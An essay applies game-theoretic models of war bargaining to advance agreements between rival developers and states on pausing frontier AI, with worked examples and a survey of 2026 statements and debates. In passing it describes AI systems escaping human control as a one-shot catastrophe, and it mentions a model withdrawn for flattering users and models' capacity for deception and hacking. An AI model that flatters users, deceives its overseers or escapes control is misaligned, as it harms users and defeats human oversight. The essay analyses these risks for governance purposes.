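# Agreeing in advance on when to stop AI development, when the risk cannot be learned by trial

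## The problem: rivals who must decide before they know

An advance agreement on stopping AI development is a deal that rival developers or governments make before the decisive evidence about its dangers exists, saying what each of them will do if stated conditions arise. Interest in such agreements comes from the fact that AI development carries a one-shot risk, meaning one whose first full occurrence is irreversible. Engineers made bridges and aeroplanes safer largely by studying the ones that failed, but if a very capable AI system escaped human control for good, nobody would be able to study the failure and try again.

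Two companies with models of about the same quality must each decide whether to train a much more capable successor, and neither knows whether it could control the result. A company that holds back alone loses customers and staff, and its rival builds the successor anyway. The choice looks much the same for two states, which most writers on the subject take to be the United States and China, except that military standing is at stake as well as revenue and no court has the authority to enforce a contract between them.

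### What a stop is worth

A bargain is an arrangement that each side prefers to having no deal, and the bargaining range is the set of all such arrangements. Whether a range exists depends on what each side expects to happen without a deal.

Some invented figures help. Developers A and B each earn 20, in any unit, if both stop where they are. If both keep building, whoever ends up ahead earns 100 and the other earns nothing, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, which costs each of them 200. Both think A has a 60% chance of coming out ahead, but A puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and B puts it at 5%. For A, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = −18. For B it is worth 0.95 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 28. B therefore turns down a plain joint stop, which would bring it only 20. But A expects to lose so much by racing that it could pay B anything between 8 and 38 and leave both better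 off by their own estimates. So the two can disagree sharply about the danger and still have a deal to make. (The payment could take the form of computing power or a share of revenue.)

Without a deal, A keeps building, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If A stopped alone, its expected result would fall to −60, because B would certainly lead and, assuming B's system is as risky as A's, the danger would remain. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is a game in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. That fits B but not quite A, which would rather stop if B stopped too (20, against 10 for continuing alone). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes itself as being in A's position. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it says it expects that it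 would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Disagreement about who will lead can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose both developers estimate the danger at 20%. If they also think the race is even, racing is worth nothing to either, and a joint stop is clearly better for both. If each believes it has an 80% chance of leading, racing is worth 24 to each, but a joint stop gives them only 40 to divide, less than the 48 needed to match what both expect from racing. At least one of them must be wrong about its chances, but neither can tell which.

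The timing of talks also matters. Farmers along a river make an advance agreement if they settle in spring how much water each will draw should the river fall below a set level. If they first meet in August, when the river is already low, they are bargaining after the evidence. They know exactly how bad the drought is, which helps, but the upstream farmer now controls the water and has little reason to share it. In AI, bargaining after the evidence would start once development had shown who leads and how large the danger is, and for a one-shot risk that evidence might be the disaster itself.

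### Who will lead, and where the danger begins

Those are separate unknowns. Companies learn who will lead little by little, as they release models and test each other's, and finding out harms nobody. At present the gaps are small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

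The other unknown is the danger threshold, the level of capability beyond which a catastrophe becomes possible. Estimates of the danger are very wide. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first company policies on the subject, wrote in *We're not ready* that the risk of a world run by misaligned AI was somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built such AI soon and on something like the current path. Research may narrow that range, but the one fully convincing way to locate the threshold is to cross it. So the parties can only choose a stopping point, which is a level they agree not to pass wherever the threshold lies, and a trigger, which is the observable event or measurement that brings the stop into force.

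Rivals may fail to agree for a few reasons, which have different remedies. One is private information, meaning what one party knows, and may misrepresent, about its own strength or intentions. An AI company, for example, knows how its unreleased models perform, and may exaggerate to impress investors or play down its progress to avoid regulators. Inspection can help, and so can a contest. Scholars who treat war as a form of bargaining describe "learning by fighting", in which battles reveal relative strength until the two sides' expectations are close enough for a settlement.

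Shared uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that no party knows. Two people about to walk across a frozen lake can be honest with each other and still not know how thick the ice is. Uncertainty about the danger threshold is mostly of this kind, so Washington and Beijing could not find the threshold just by being candid with each other.

A commitment problem arises when a party would later gain by breaking a promise, so others do not believe the promise. A householder hesitates to pay a builder the whole price in advance, because a builder who already has the money has less reason to turn up. The job may therefore not happen, even though both would gain from it. Anthropic sees the same problem in a joint pause, because whoever carried on in secret could take the lead, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

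### The if-then commitment

The best-known tool for deciding before the evidence arrives is the if-then commitment. The phrase was in use by October 2023, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* urged the major AI companies to set out the specific safety measures they would take if specific dangerous capabilities appeared in their systems. Karnofsky gave the idea its fullest early statement in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The general form is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both.

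His worked example concerns weapons. In paraphrase, the whole commitment runs:

> If a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer will (a) deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and (b) store the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Until the developer can do both, it will neither deploy nor store the model.

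In notes, Karnofsky made the vague terms more specific. The malicious person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. Because the developer is not allowed even to store a model that has crossed the threshold, it would probably have to pause training at the first signs of approaching it. Tests should therefore leave a buffer, triggering the "then" part when a model is close to the capability and before it clearly has it.

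The promise appeals to rivals who disagree because they don't have to settle their disagreement first. Someone who expects the capability next year will think the promise valuable, and someone who never expects it will think the promise a small burden, since it requires little of them beyond running the tests. Karnofsky presented it as a compromise between these two groups.

The sample commitment is still some way from an agreement between rivals, since it binds only one company. Its safeguards are also hard to build but easy to describe, whereas nobody can yet say with confidence what safeguards a system that might escape its developers' control would need. Karnofsky himself doubted that tests could ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early versions include an escape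 clause releasing a company if a rival outside the scheme came close to overtaking it, and thought that regulation and probably international coordination would have to follow. Companies did adopt if-then commitments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them as a key part of company safety frameworks.

### Three answers

One view is that the world should agree on triggers now, so that it has the option to slow or pause AI development before it needs to, because working out how to do so under pressure will take too long. Anthropic says this would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others have stopped. The terms would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

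The trigger is hard to write. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the AI researchers interviewed were split on whether such "red lines" would work. One former frontier-lab researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought that the more exactly a threshold is defined, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger that worried people.

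Some people would wait for evidence and bargain then, because they think that people who act early will probably act on the wrong thing. The most prominent defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the phrase "AI as normal technology". A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell summarises their point as being that even if superintelligence does bring existential risks one day, any preparations made now will turn out to be mistargeted. They object to aggressive safety laws but leave room for rules on present harms such as deepfakes. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research to reject the premise that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* adds that delay would mean forgoing cures and robotic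 labour.

Others take the danger seriously but would wait before pausing. *AI pause*, an essay by an opponent of waiting, lists their reasons: the models are not dangerous yet, a later pause would let safety researchers use better AI, the public will tolerate only so much pausing, and a false alarm would discredit the next warning. Amodei (2026) argues from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He says that studying the models of that day to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds current models a rich source of insight, and he now wants development to slow down. This is an example of waiting for evidence going well, but it tells us little about a case in which the informative models and the uncontrollable ones arrive together.

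Some people want to stop AI development now, without waiting for a trigger. *Taking control* (2023) argues that conditional promises let the race continue until someone proves danger, when developers should have to produce affirmative evidence of safety. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* adds that a developer close to building dangerous AI will face a certain loss if it pauses and an uncertain catastrophe if it continues, which gives it a strong incentive to persuade itself that the catastrophe is unlikely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. Even this position includes a condition for restarting. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*,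 Lifland (2026) would resume development if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

### The July 2026 statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories of the version with 1,171 signatures include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They add that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without necessarily halting them, so that safety work can keep up.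 The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but name no stopping point or trigger. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, so that each company knows the others see the problem too. The signatories were still a small minority of staff, at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, according to a count reproduced by thezvi (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

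The question matters in December 2026 because the people closest to the technology have said those tools are missing and governments have made little progress in supplying them, while development continues. At the end of September, the White House obtained a voluntary accord from American technology companies. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president also turned down calls for cooperation with Beijing, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. That progress included steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",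 proposes speed limits in law, and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince it.

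## How fighting settles a disagreement

Most wars between states end in a deal, and the sides could have had similar terms without the war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't make the deal first. A peaceful division of whatever they were fighting over could have given each government as much as it expected to gain by fighting, without the losses of war. So even if each government expected to gain more than it lost, that doesn't explain why they fought. Something must stop them from finding that division or agreeing to it.

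### When a deal exists

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide at any point. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p. Whichever side wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. So A will accept any share larger than p − cA, and B will let A have any share smaller than p + cB. The bargaining range between those two points has width cA + cB, the combined losses from fighting, so it exists whenever those losses are above zero.

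Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100, who can instead pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The result requires that the sides can divide the prize or use side payments instead, and that governments don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold.

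It also needs the sides to have similar ideas about who would win. Let A put its own chance of winning at pA, and let B put A's chance at pB. A now holds out for pA − cA, while B will concede no more than pB + cB. A deal exists only if the first of these is no larger than the second, which means:

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

In other words, the two can disagree about A's chances by as much as the war would cost them together, but no more.

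Say A puts its chance at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A demands at least 0.6 of the territory and B will give up at most 0.5, so no border suits both. They fight. After some battles, A has found B's army better than it expected, and B has found the same about A's. A's estimate falls to 0.6 and B's rises to 0.5. A will now take anything from 0.5 upwards and B will concede anything up to 0.6, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6 is acceptable to both. (The 0.1 here is each side's cost of fighting on. What they have already spent is gone whatever they decide.)

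Governments would lose much less if they could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know before the war. If two rational governments had the same information, Fearon argues, they would reach the same estimate, so a difference between their estimates suggests that at least one knows something the other doesn't. But a government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival knows this. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It was also willing to compromise, but Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japanese troops.

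Proof can be too dangerous to give even when it would convince the other side. Slantchev (2014) gives the example of China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. American leaders looked hard for signs that China would intervene, found none, and sent their troops north. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by marching them at night. Slantchev thinks the United States would have stayed out if it had seen them. But it might also have bombed them, and China had no air cover.

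### What battles and refused offers reveal

An army can't easily fake winning a battle, so fighting produces information that talks don't. Harrison Wagner argued in *Bargaining and War* (2000) that this information is in some ways better than anything a government can infer from how its rival negotiates. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) presents a model in which the two sides learn from both fighting and negotiating. They take turns making offers, and each time one refuses, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives. Only one side knows how likely each is to win a battle. The other revises its estimate after each result by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

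In a simplified example with invented numbers, A thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak, in which case A wins 70% of battles, or strong, in which case A wins 30%. After one defeat, A should put the chance of a weak opponent at 30%, and after two, at about 16%. If A then wins a battle, it should raise its estimate back to 30%. Because A can win or lose against either kind of opponent, each battle gives it only partial evidence, and no run of battles completely rules out either kind.

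A refused offer can sometimes reveal an opponent's strength. If A proposes terms that a weak opponent would gladly accept and B refuses, A can conclude that B isn't weak. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* described a sequence in which the uninformed side opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. A moderately strong opponent refuses and makes a reasonable counteroffer. A very strong one makes an absurd demand and fights another battle, because it can withstand the delay and a weaker state trying the same bluff could not. The uninformed side then offers terms that an opponent of any strength would accept. This exact sequence isn't safe to rely on, because Slantchev's correction to the paper (2006) reported a mistake in how the proof calculated the uninformed side's beliefs.

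Other models contain similar reasoning. In Robert Powell's model, circulated in 2001 and published in 2004, the uninformed side makes all the offers and improves them each time its opponent refuses, so weaker opponents settle early and stronger ones hold out. Each round of fighting could also cause one of the states to collapse. Offers rise in the same way in Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model, but each battle uses up some of the armies' limited resources, so fighting changes the balance of power as well as revealing it.

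Slantchev thinks that offers and refusals carry more information than battles do, because the fog of war makes battles hard to interpret. He acknowledges that this result comes partly from his model's assumption that a side that rejects an offer must always make another. Real governments often refuse to talk until there is an armistice. One reason, according to Mastro and Siegel (2023), is that a state that opens negotiations leads its enemy to think it can't hold out much longer, which makes escalation more attractive. Battles therefore probably convey more of the information in real wars than in Slantchev's model.

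The same reasoning explains why most wars stop well short of total defeat. Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once the sides can learn nothing more from it. They need to agree only roughly on how likely each outcome is, not on who would eventually win. In the example with the divided territory, A still thinks it would probably win when it settles, and B thinks the chances are even. They would lose another 0.2 between them by fighting to the end, and a border somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 would give each side at least as much as it expects from fighting on. The model also implies that wars last longer when the sides start less certain of each other's strength.

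The record fits reasonably well with the idea that fighting settles disagreements by teaching each side how strong the other is. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars. If fear of broken promises were the only obstacle to peace, we would expect wars to end in outright defeat or when an outside power enforced the terms. But learning isn't always enough to end a war. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities and most analysts expected it to win quickly. The attack on Kyiv failed, which should have corrected that estimate, but the war was still going on two years later.

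### Can rational rivals both be too optimistic?

The idea that wars start when both sides overrate their chances, known as mutual optimism, goes back to the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism alone can't cause a war between rational states. They start with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

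Neither player should agree to play, whatever they roll. A naive player would agree with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob won't play with a 3 or less, so if Alice has a 4, she can at best tie. She should decline, and so should Bob if he has a 4. That makes 5 the lowest number with which anyone would play, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should decline too. Only players with a 6 are left, and they should also decline, because they would tie and pay the fee for nothing.

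Each government has private knowledge about its own forces. If the other side is also willing to fight, that is evidence that one's own chances are worse than they seemed, and a rational government should take it into account. Fey and Ramsay prove that war never happens in a broad class of games where war requires both sides to be willing, either side can choose a settlement instead, and both begin with the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is. The result still holds under some lapses in rationality, such as ignoring unwelcome news.

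Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied in 2011 that the result depends entirely on the second of those conditions. If either side can always choose the settlement, it can force peace on a rival that would rather fight. In one of their examples, war is worth 1/4 to each side, and the settlement gives 4/5 to one and 1/5 to the other. The side with 1/5 would do better by fighting, but the rules don't allow it. A country can't decline an invasion the way Alice can decline a bet. A gambler with a strong hand also wants to look weak so that others will play, while a strong state that prefers a good settlement to war wants to look strong. Its difficulty is that weak states try to look strong too.

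Optimism about a rival's weakness can lead to war. Suppose a state S makes one final offer to a rival D, proposing how to divide a prize worth 1. D has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 0.4 chance if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong D will therefore refuse anything below 0.6, but a weak one will accept 0.3. Suppose also that S thinks the two cases equally likely. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves S with 0.4. Offering 0.3 gives S an even chance of keeping 0.7 and an even chance of war, where its expected payoff is 0.2, for an average of 0.45. S therefore makes the low offer, and if D turns out to be strong, they fight. With these numbers, S will make the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that D is strong is less than 0.6.

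This example also shows a limit to the inequality above. Narrowing a disagreement makes a settlement possible but doesn't guarantee one. On average, S puts D's chance of winning at 0.55, while a strong D knows it is 0.7. The 0.15 difference is less than the joint cost of 0.2, so any share for D between 0.6 and 0.65 would leave both better off than war by their own estimates. S gambles anyway, because it might get a much better deal.

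In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) dropped the assumption that either side can impose peace. They also objected that only one side, D, has a secret in their critics' model, so the optimism isn't really mutual. They compare mutual optimism to two graduate students both being in their shared office. Someone who sees a light on in an office with both students there might think it takes two people to turn it on, until they see a light on in an office with only one.

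*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which war can start even though every government thinks that war is, on average, worse than the settlement. A government's decision to hold back matters only if its rival also holds back, and if only vulnerable governments hold back, a rival that does so is worth attacking. The same example also has an outcome in which nobody attacks, so war is not inevitable there.

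Debs defends a version of mutual optimism in which the rivals are hopeful about different things. The stronger state hopes the weaker one will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker state hopes to survive that battle and then find its enemy unwilling to fight a long war. Debs applies this to the Pacific War of 1941–45, between the United States and Japan.

Slantchev and Tarar seem right that no government can count on a peace that its rival would rather fight than accept, and this makes the dice argument much weaker. Fey and Ramsay seem right that one overconfident side can be enough to cause a war. Neither point undermines the idea that governments learn by fighting, because in both accounts they have private information that talks alone may not reveal.

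### The same facts, read differently

So far, the sides have disagreed because they knew different things. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam let the sides start with different beliefs that don't come from private information, and found that war can follow. For example, two general staffs might study the same exercises and reach opposite conclusions about whether attackers or defenders win modern wars. Sharing documents won't help, because both already have them. Alice's reasoning won't help either, because each side already knows what the other thinks and considers it mistaken.

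Fearon finds such disagreements entirely plausible but not fully rational. Fey and Ramsay show that they can always be redescribed as cases where the sides start from the same beliefs and then process information imperfectly. They prefer this second description because it helps explain where the disagreement comes from. For anyone negotiating a deal, the choice of description matters less than how to resolve the disagreement. Openness alone won't resolve it, but events might. In an earlier model by Smith and Stam, from 2001, battle results gradually reduce the disagreement until both sides expect a stalemate and settle.

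How quickly this happens depends on how sure they were to begin with. Suppose A is 90% confident that attackers have the advantage, and B thinks there is only a 20% chance of it. If attackers have the advantage, A wins 70% of battles, and if not, 30%. Assume those are also A's chances of winning the whole war. A then puts its chance of victory at 0.66 and B puts it at 0.38, a gap of 0.28. If A loses a battle, the gap hardly changes, because both of them lower their estimates of A's chances. After three straight defeats, the estimates are about 0.47 and 0.31, a gap of 0.16. If the war costs each side 0.1, or 0.2 in total, the gap is now small enough for them to settle. If A had been completely certain at the start, no number of defeats would have changed its mind.

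Uncertainty need not prevent a deal when both sides share it. Say A has a new weapon and nobody, including A, knows whether it works. A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. If both sides think the weapon is as likely to work as not, both put A's chance at 0.5. If fighting would also do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, they can agree on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If both became 80% confident in the weapon, the range would move to between 0.58 and 0.78 but stay just as wide.

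Now suppose A is 80% confident that the weapon works and B only 30%. Their estimates of A's chances are 0.68 and 0.38, and there is no deal. Slantchev's lecture notes give the general rule: no acceptable division exists if

(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB

where qA and qB are the probabilities that A and B give to the case in which A is strong, and pH and pL are A's chances of winning if it is strong and if it is weak. When the sides agree, qA − qB is zero and the condition can't hold, however little they know. When they disagree, the harm depends on how much the unknown fact matters. If the weapon could only move A's chances from 0.4 to 0.6, the same disagreement about it would shift their estimates apart by just 0.1, and they could settle. Slantchev mentions untested technology as something that can make war more likely for this reason, and the danger threshold in AI raises the same difficulty.

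### What learning by fighting needs

To settle a disagreement by fighting, the sides must be able to fight more than once. They usually learn too little from one battle, because luck, weather or bad orders can decide it, and these only begin to cancel out over several. After a single defeat, the two general staffs still disagreed almost as much as before.

To learn from fighting, both sides also have to survive the battles. Fearon's basic model leaves no room for learning, because war is a single random draw that ends the dispute, and a loser that discovers its estimate was wrong has nothing left to bargain with. If every battle has a 10% chance of destroying one side, both sides will survive three battles about 73% of the time. If the chance is 50%, that falls to 12.5%. Most wars leave room for learning because the stakes of most battles are much smaller than those of the whole war.

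Finally, the result has to depend on what the sides disagree about. If A would win a battle just as often with a broken weapon as with a working one, the outcome of that battle shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the weapon. In the first months of a war, the sides may learn whether the weaker country's army will collapse, but they learn much less about whether voters in the stronger country will put up with five years of fighting.

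## What building can and cannot reveal about a one-shot risk

An AI race shows who leads much as a war shows which army is stronger. A company that comes second can usually compete again, and the better model tends to do better in tests and with customers. If two developers both expect to be ahead in a year, that year's releases will show at least one of them that it was wrong.

Building also reveals how current systems fail. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. In a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, treats the case as a sign of hurried releases. It is also an example of ordinary trial and error, because the failure did limited damage and OpenAI could fix it.

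None of this settles whether people could control a system much stronger than any that exists. Even if developers built one and kept control of it, they would learn less from that than they might expect.

### What survival teaches

Suppose two rivals think there is an even chance that every further step in capability is harmless, and an even chance that every step carries a 20% risk of ruin. They take three steps and nothing bad happens. In the harmless case they were certain to get this far. In the dangerous case their chance of getting this far was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the dangerous case is now:

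(0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34

So their estimate has fallen from 50% to about 34%, and the risk they see in the next step from 10% to just under 7%. At the start, the three steps together carried a 24% chance of ruin, which is a large risk to take for a modest change of opinion.

Smaller steps wouldn't have made it cheaper. Let p be the probability of the dangerous case at the start and q its probability after a run of safe steps. The harmless case always survives, so it makes up (1 − p)/S of all the ways to survive, where S is the overall chance of surviving. That fraction must also equal 1 − q, so S is (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the chance of ruin along the way is:

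1 − S = (p − q)/(1 − q)

To get from 50% down to 10% by survival alone, the rivals must accept a 44% chance of ruin, which is most of the 50% risk they wanted to find out about. The formula doesn't include the size of the steps, so this holds whether they take two large steps or fifty small ones.

A bad result here would leave no one to learn from it, whereas an army can learn from defeat as well as victory. The formula assumes that survival is the only evidence, but if dangerous steps also tend to cause accidents that people recover from, rivals can learn more at less risk.

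Safe steps can even make rivals' risk estimates diverge when both sides reason correctly. Suppose A holds the view just described, while B is sure that the danger threshold lies somewhere in the next ten steps and thinks each step is equally likely to cross it. Both put the risk of the next step at 10%. After three safe steps, A puts it at just under 7%. B has only seven possible places left for the threshold, so B puts it at one in seven, or about 14%.

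### Finding a threshold by crossing it

B's picture of the danger resembles one that economists use for lakes, fisheries and ice sheets. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, gives the example of several people drawing on one freshwater reservoir. If the water table falls too low, seawater gets in and spoils the reservoir permanently. Nobody knows what level of use would cause this, but the present level has never caused harm, so everyone knows that it is safe. If they draw more and the water stays fresh, they learn that the new level is safe too, but nothing about how close it is to the one that would spoil the reservoir.

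If crossing the threshold is equally disastrous however far past it users go, approaching it gradually has no benefit. In B's case, taking three steps at once carries a 30% risk. Taken one at a time, the steps carry risks of 10%, 11% and 12.5%, which combine to the same 30%. So in Diekert's model, users who experiment do so only once, at the beginning, and then stay where they are.

Someone who wants to build AI gradually therefore needs a further reason. In Diekert's model, repeated small experiments can make sense if going further past the threshold does enough extra damage. This could apply to AI, since a system slightly beyond the danger threshold might be easier to contain than one far beyond it. Another reason is that AI developers can stop and study each model before they build the next. The basic model excludes this possibility because it assumes that users learn only by drawing more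 water.

Diekert also asks what users do when nobody can enforce a limit. Each user keeps the gain from drawing more while all share the risk, so when they experiment they tend to go too far. But if the safe level is valuable enough, staying there can be an equilibrium, meaning that no user gains by being the only one to draw more. If the same holds for AI, a joint stop would be easier to sustain once existing models are worth a great deal, because everyone would have more to lose. I would not rely heavily on this, since Diekert's users are identical, share the safe amount equally and have the same beliefs about the threshold. AI developers disagree about the danger, and they compete largely to be ahead.

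In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Scher would brake now or fairly soon. The driver can't tell how much road is left just because the car hasn't gone over yet. How long to stay stopped depends on whether the fog will lift.

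### Whether waiting would teach anything

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to wait even when going ahead looks good on average. A government that is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam can wait and still build next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't get the old one back. If better information will arrive later, building now gives up the chance to use it. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and someone who considers only the average outcome will leave it out.

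Suppose, using invented figures, that building a much stronger system brings a gain of 100 if people can control it and a loss of 800 if they can't, and that there is a 10% chance they can't. Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10, so it looks slightly better than never building. If everyone instead waits a year, the gain falls to 90.

| What a year of research achieves | Value of waiting |
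|---|---|
| It reveals nothing | 1 |
| It gives the right answer 80% of the time | 49 |
| It always gives the right answer | 81 |

The research doesn't have to be very good. With these figures, waiting beats building now if research gives the right answer more than about 56% of the time. If research reveals nothing, waiting only delays the same gamble.

This is the issue behind Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents, and they weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little chance of studying those behaviours in them. They can study them now, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. (Alignment means getting AI systems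 to pursue the aims their developers intend.)

I find this persuasive about what a pause could study. But if models become more informative as they become more capable, the most useful time to pause is just before the danger threshold, and nobody knows where that is. The judgement about 2023 also relies partly on hindsight. Developers carried on and no catastrophe followed, but that by itself is weak evidence, as calculated above. The better evidence that they were right to continue is that the models plainly lacked the abilities needed to do enormous harm.

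In a race, one developer can't preserve the option alone. It is valuable only if everyone able to build the system waits.

### Does a longer wait bring its own danger?

In the example, waiting meant losing only some of the benefits. In her chapter of the RAND volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that delay can do more harm than that. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, seems to be coming but states can't tell how far their rivals have got. (AGI usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person.) A state in that position tends to assume the worst, and may strike before its rival gets stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks AI is harder to observe than missiles,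 because much of the progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters.

She would therefore rather move quickly, provided rivals can see things like test results and the scale of each other's training. She also hopes AGI would make crises less likely. Governments could use it, for example, to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect their own economies.

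Brundage argues the opposite in the next chapter. Companies in a fierce race cut corners, and he thinks they are already doing so. He says outside testing before a release typically lasts a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Speed also makes him more worried about a first strike, because if the balance of power can change within weeks, a government that fears its rival is close to a decisive advantage has little time to check.

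With shorter testing, developers also learn less from each model before taking the next step, which they are just as sure to take. In terms of the earlier calculation, they rely more on survival and less on research.

Kreps's argument deals well with uncertainty over who is ahead, but much less well with uncertainty about the danger threshold, which all the rivals share. When she considers the objection that rapid development might end in catastrophe, she discusses secretive, half-finished systems and factual errors that lead to escalation, but says little about a system that people can't control. Her proposed remedies, which include tracking computing power and auditing hardware, could also work at a slower pace, so her argument supports making the race visible more than it supports making it fast.

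Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. States would have many more chances to misjudge each other over two decades of suspicion than over two years.

### The argument that there is only one try

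Studying today's models helps only if the lessons still apply to much stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they will. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers must align a system while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it is strong enough to do so. All the testing therefore takes place before the system is capable of the disaster they fear.

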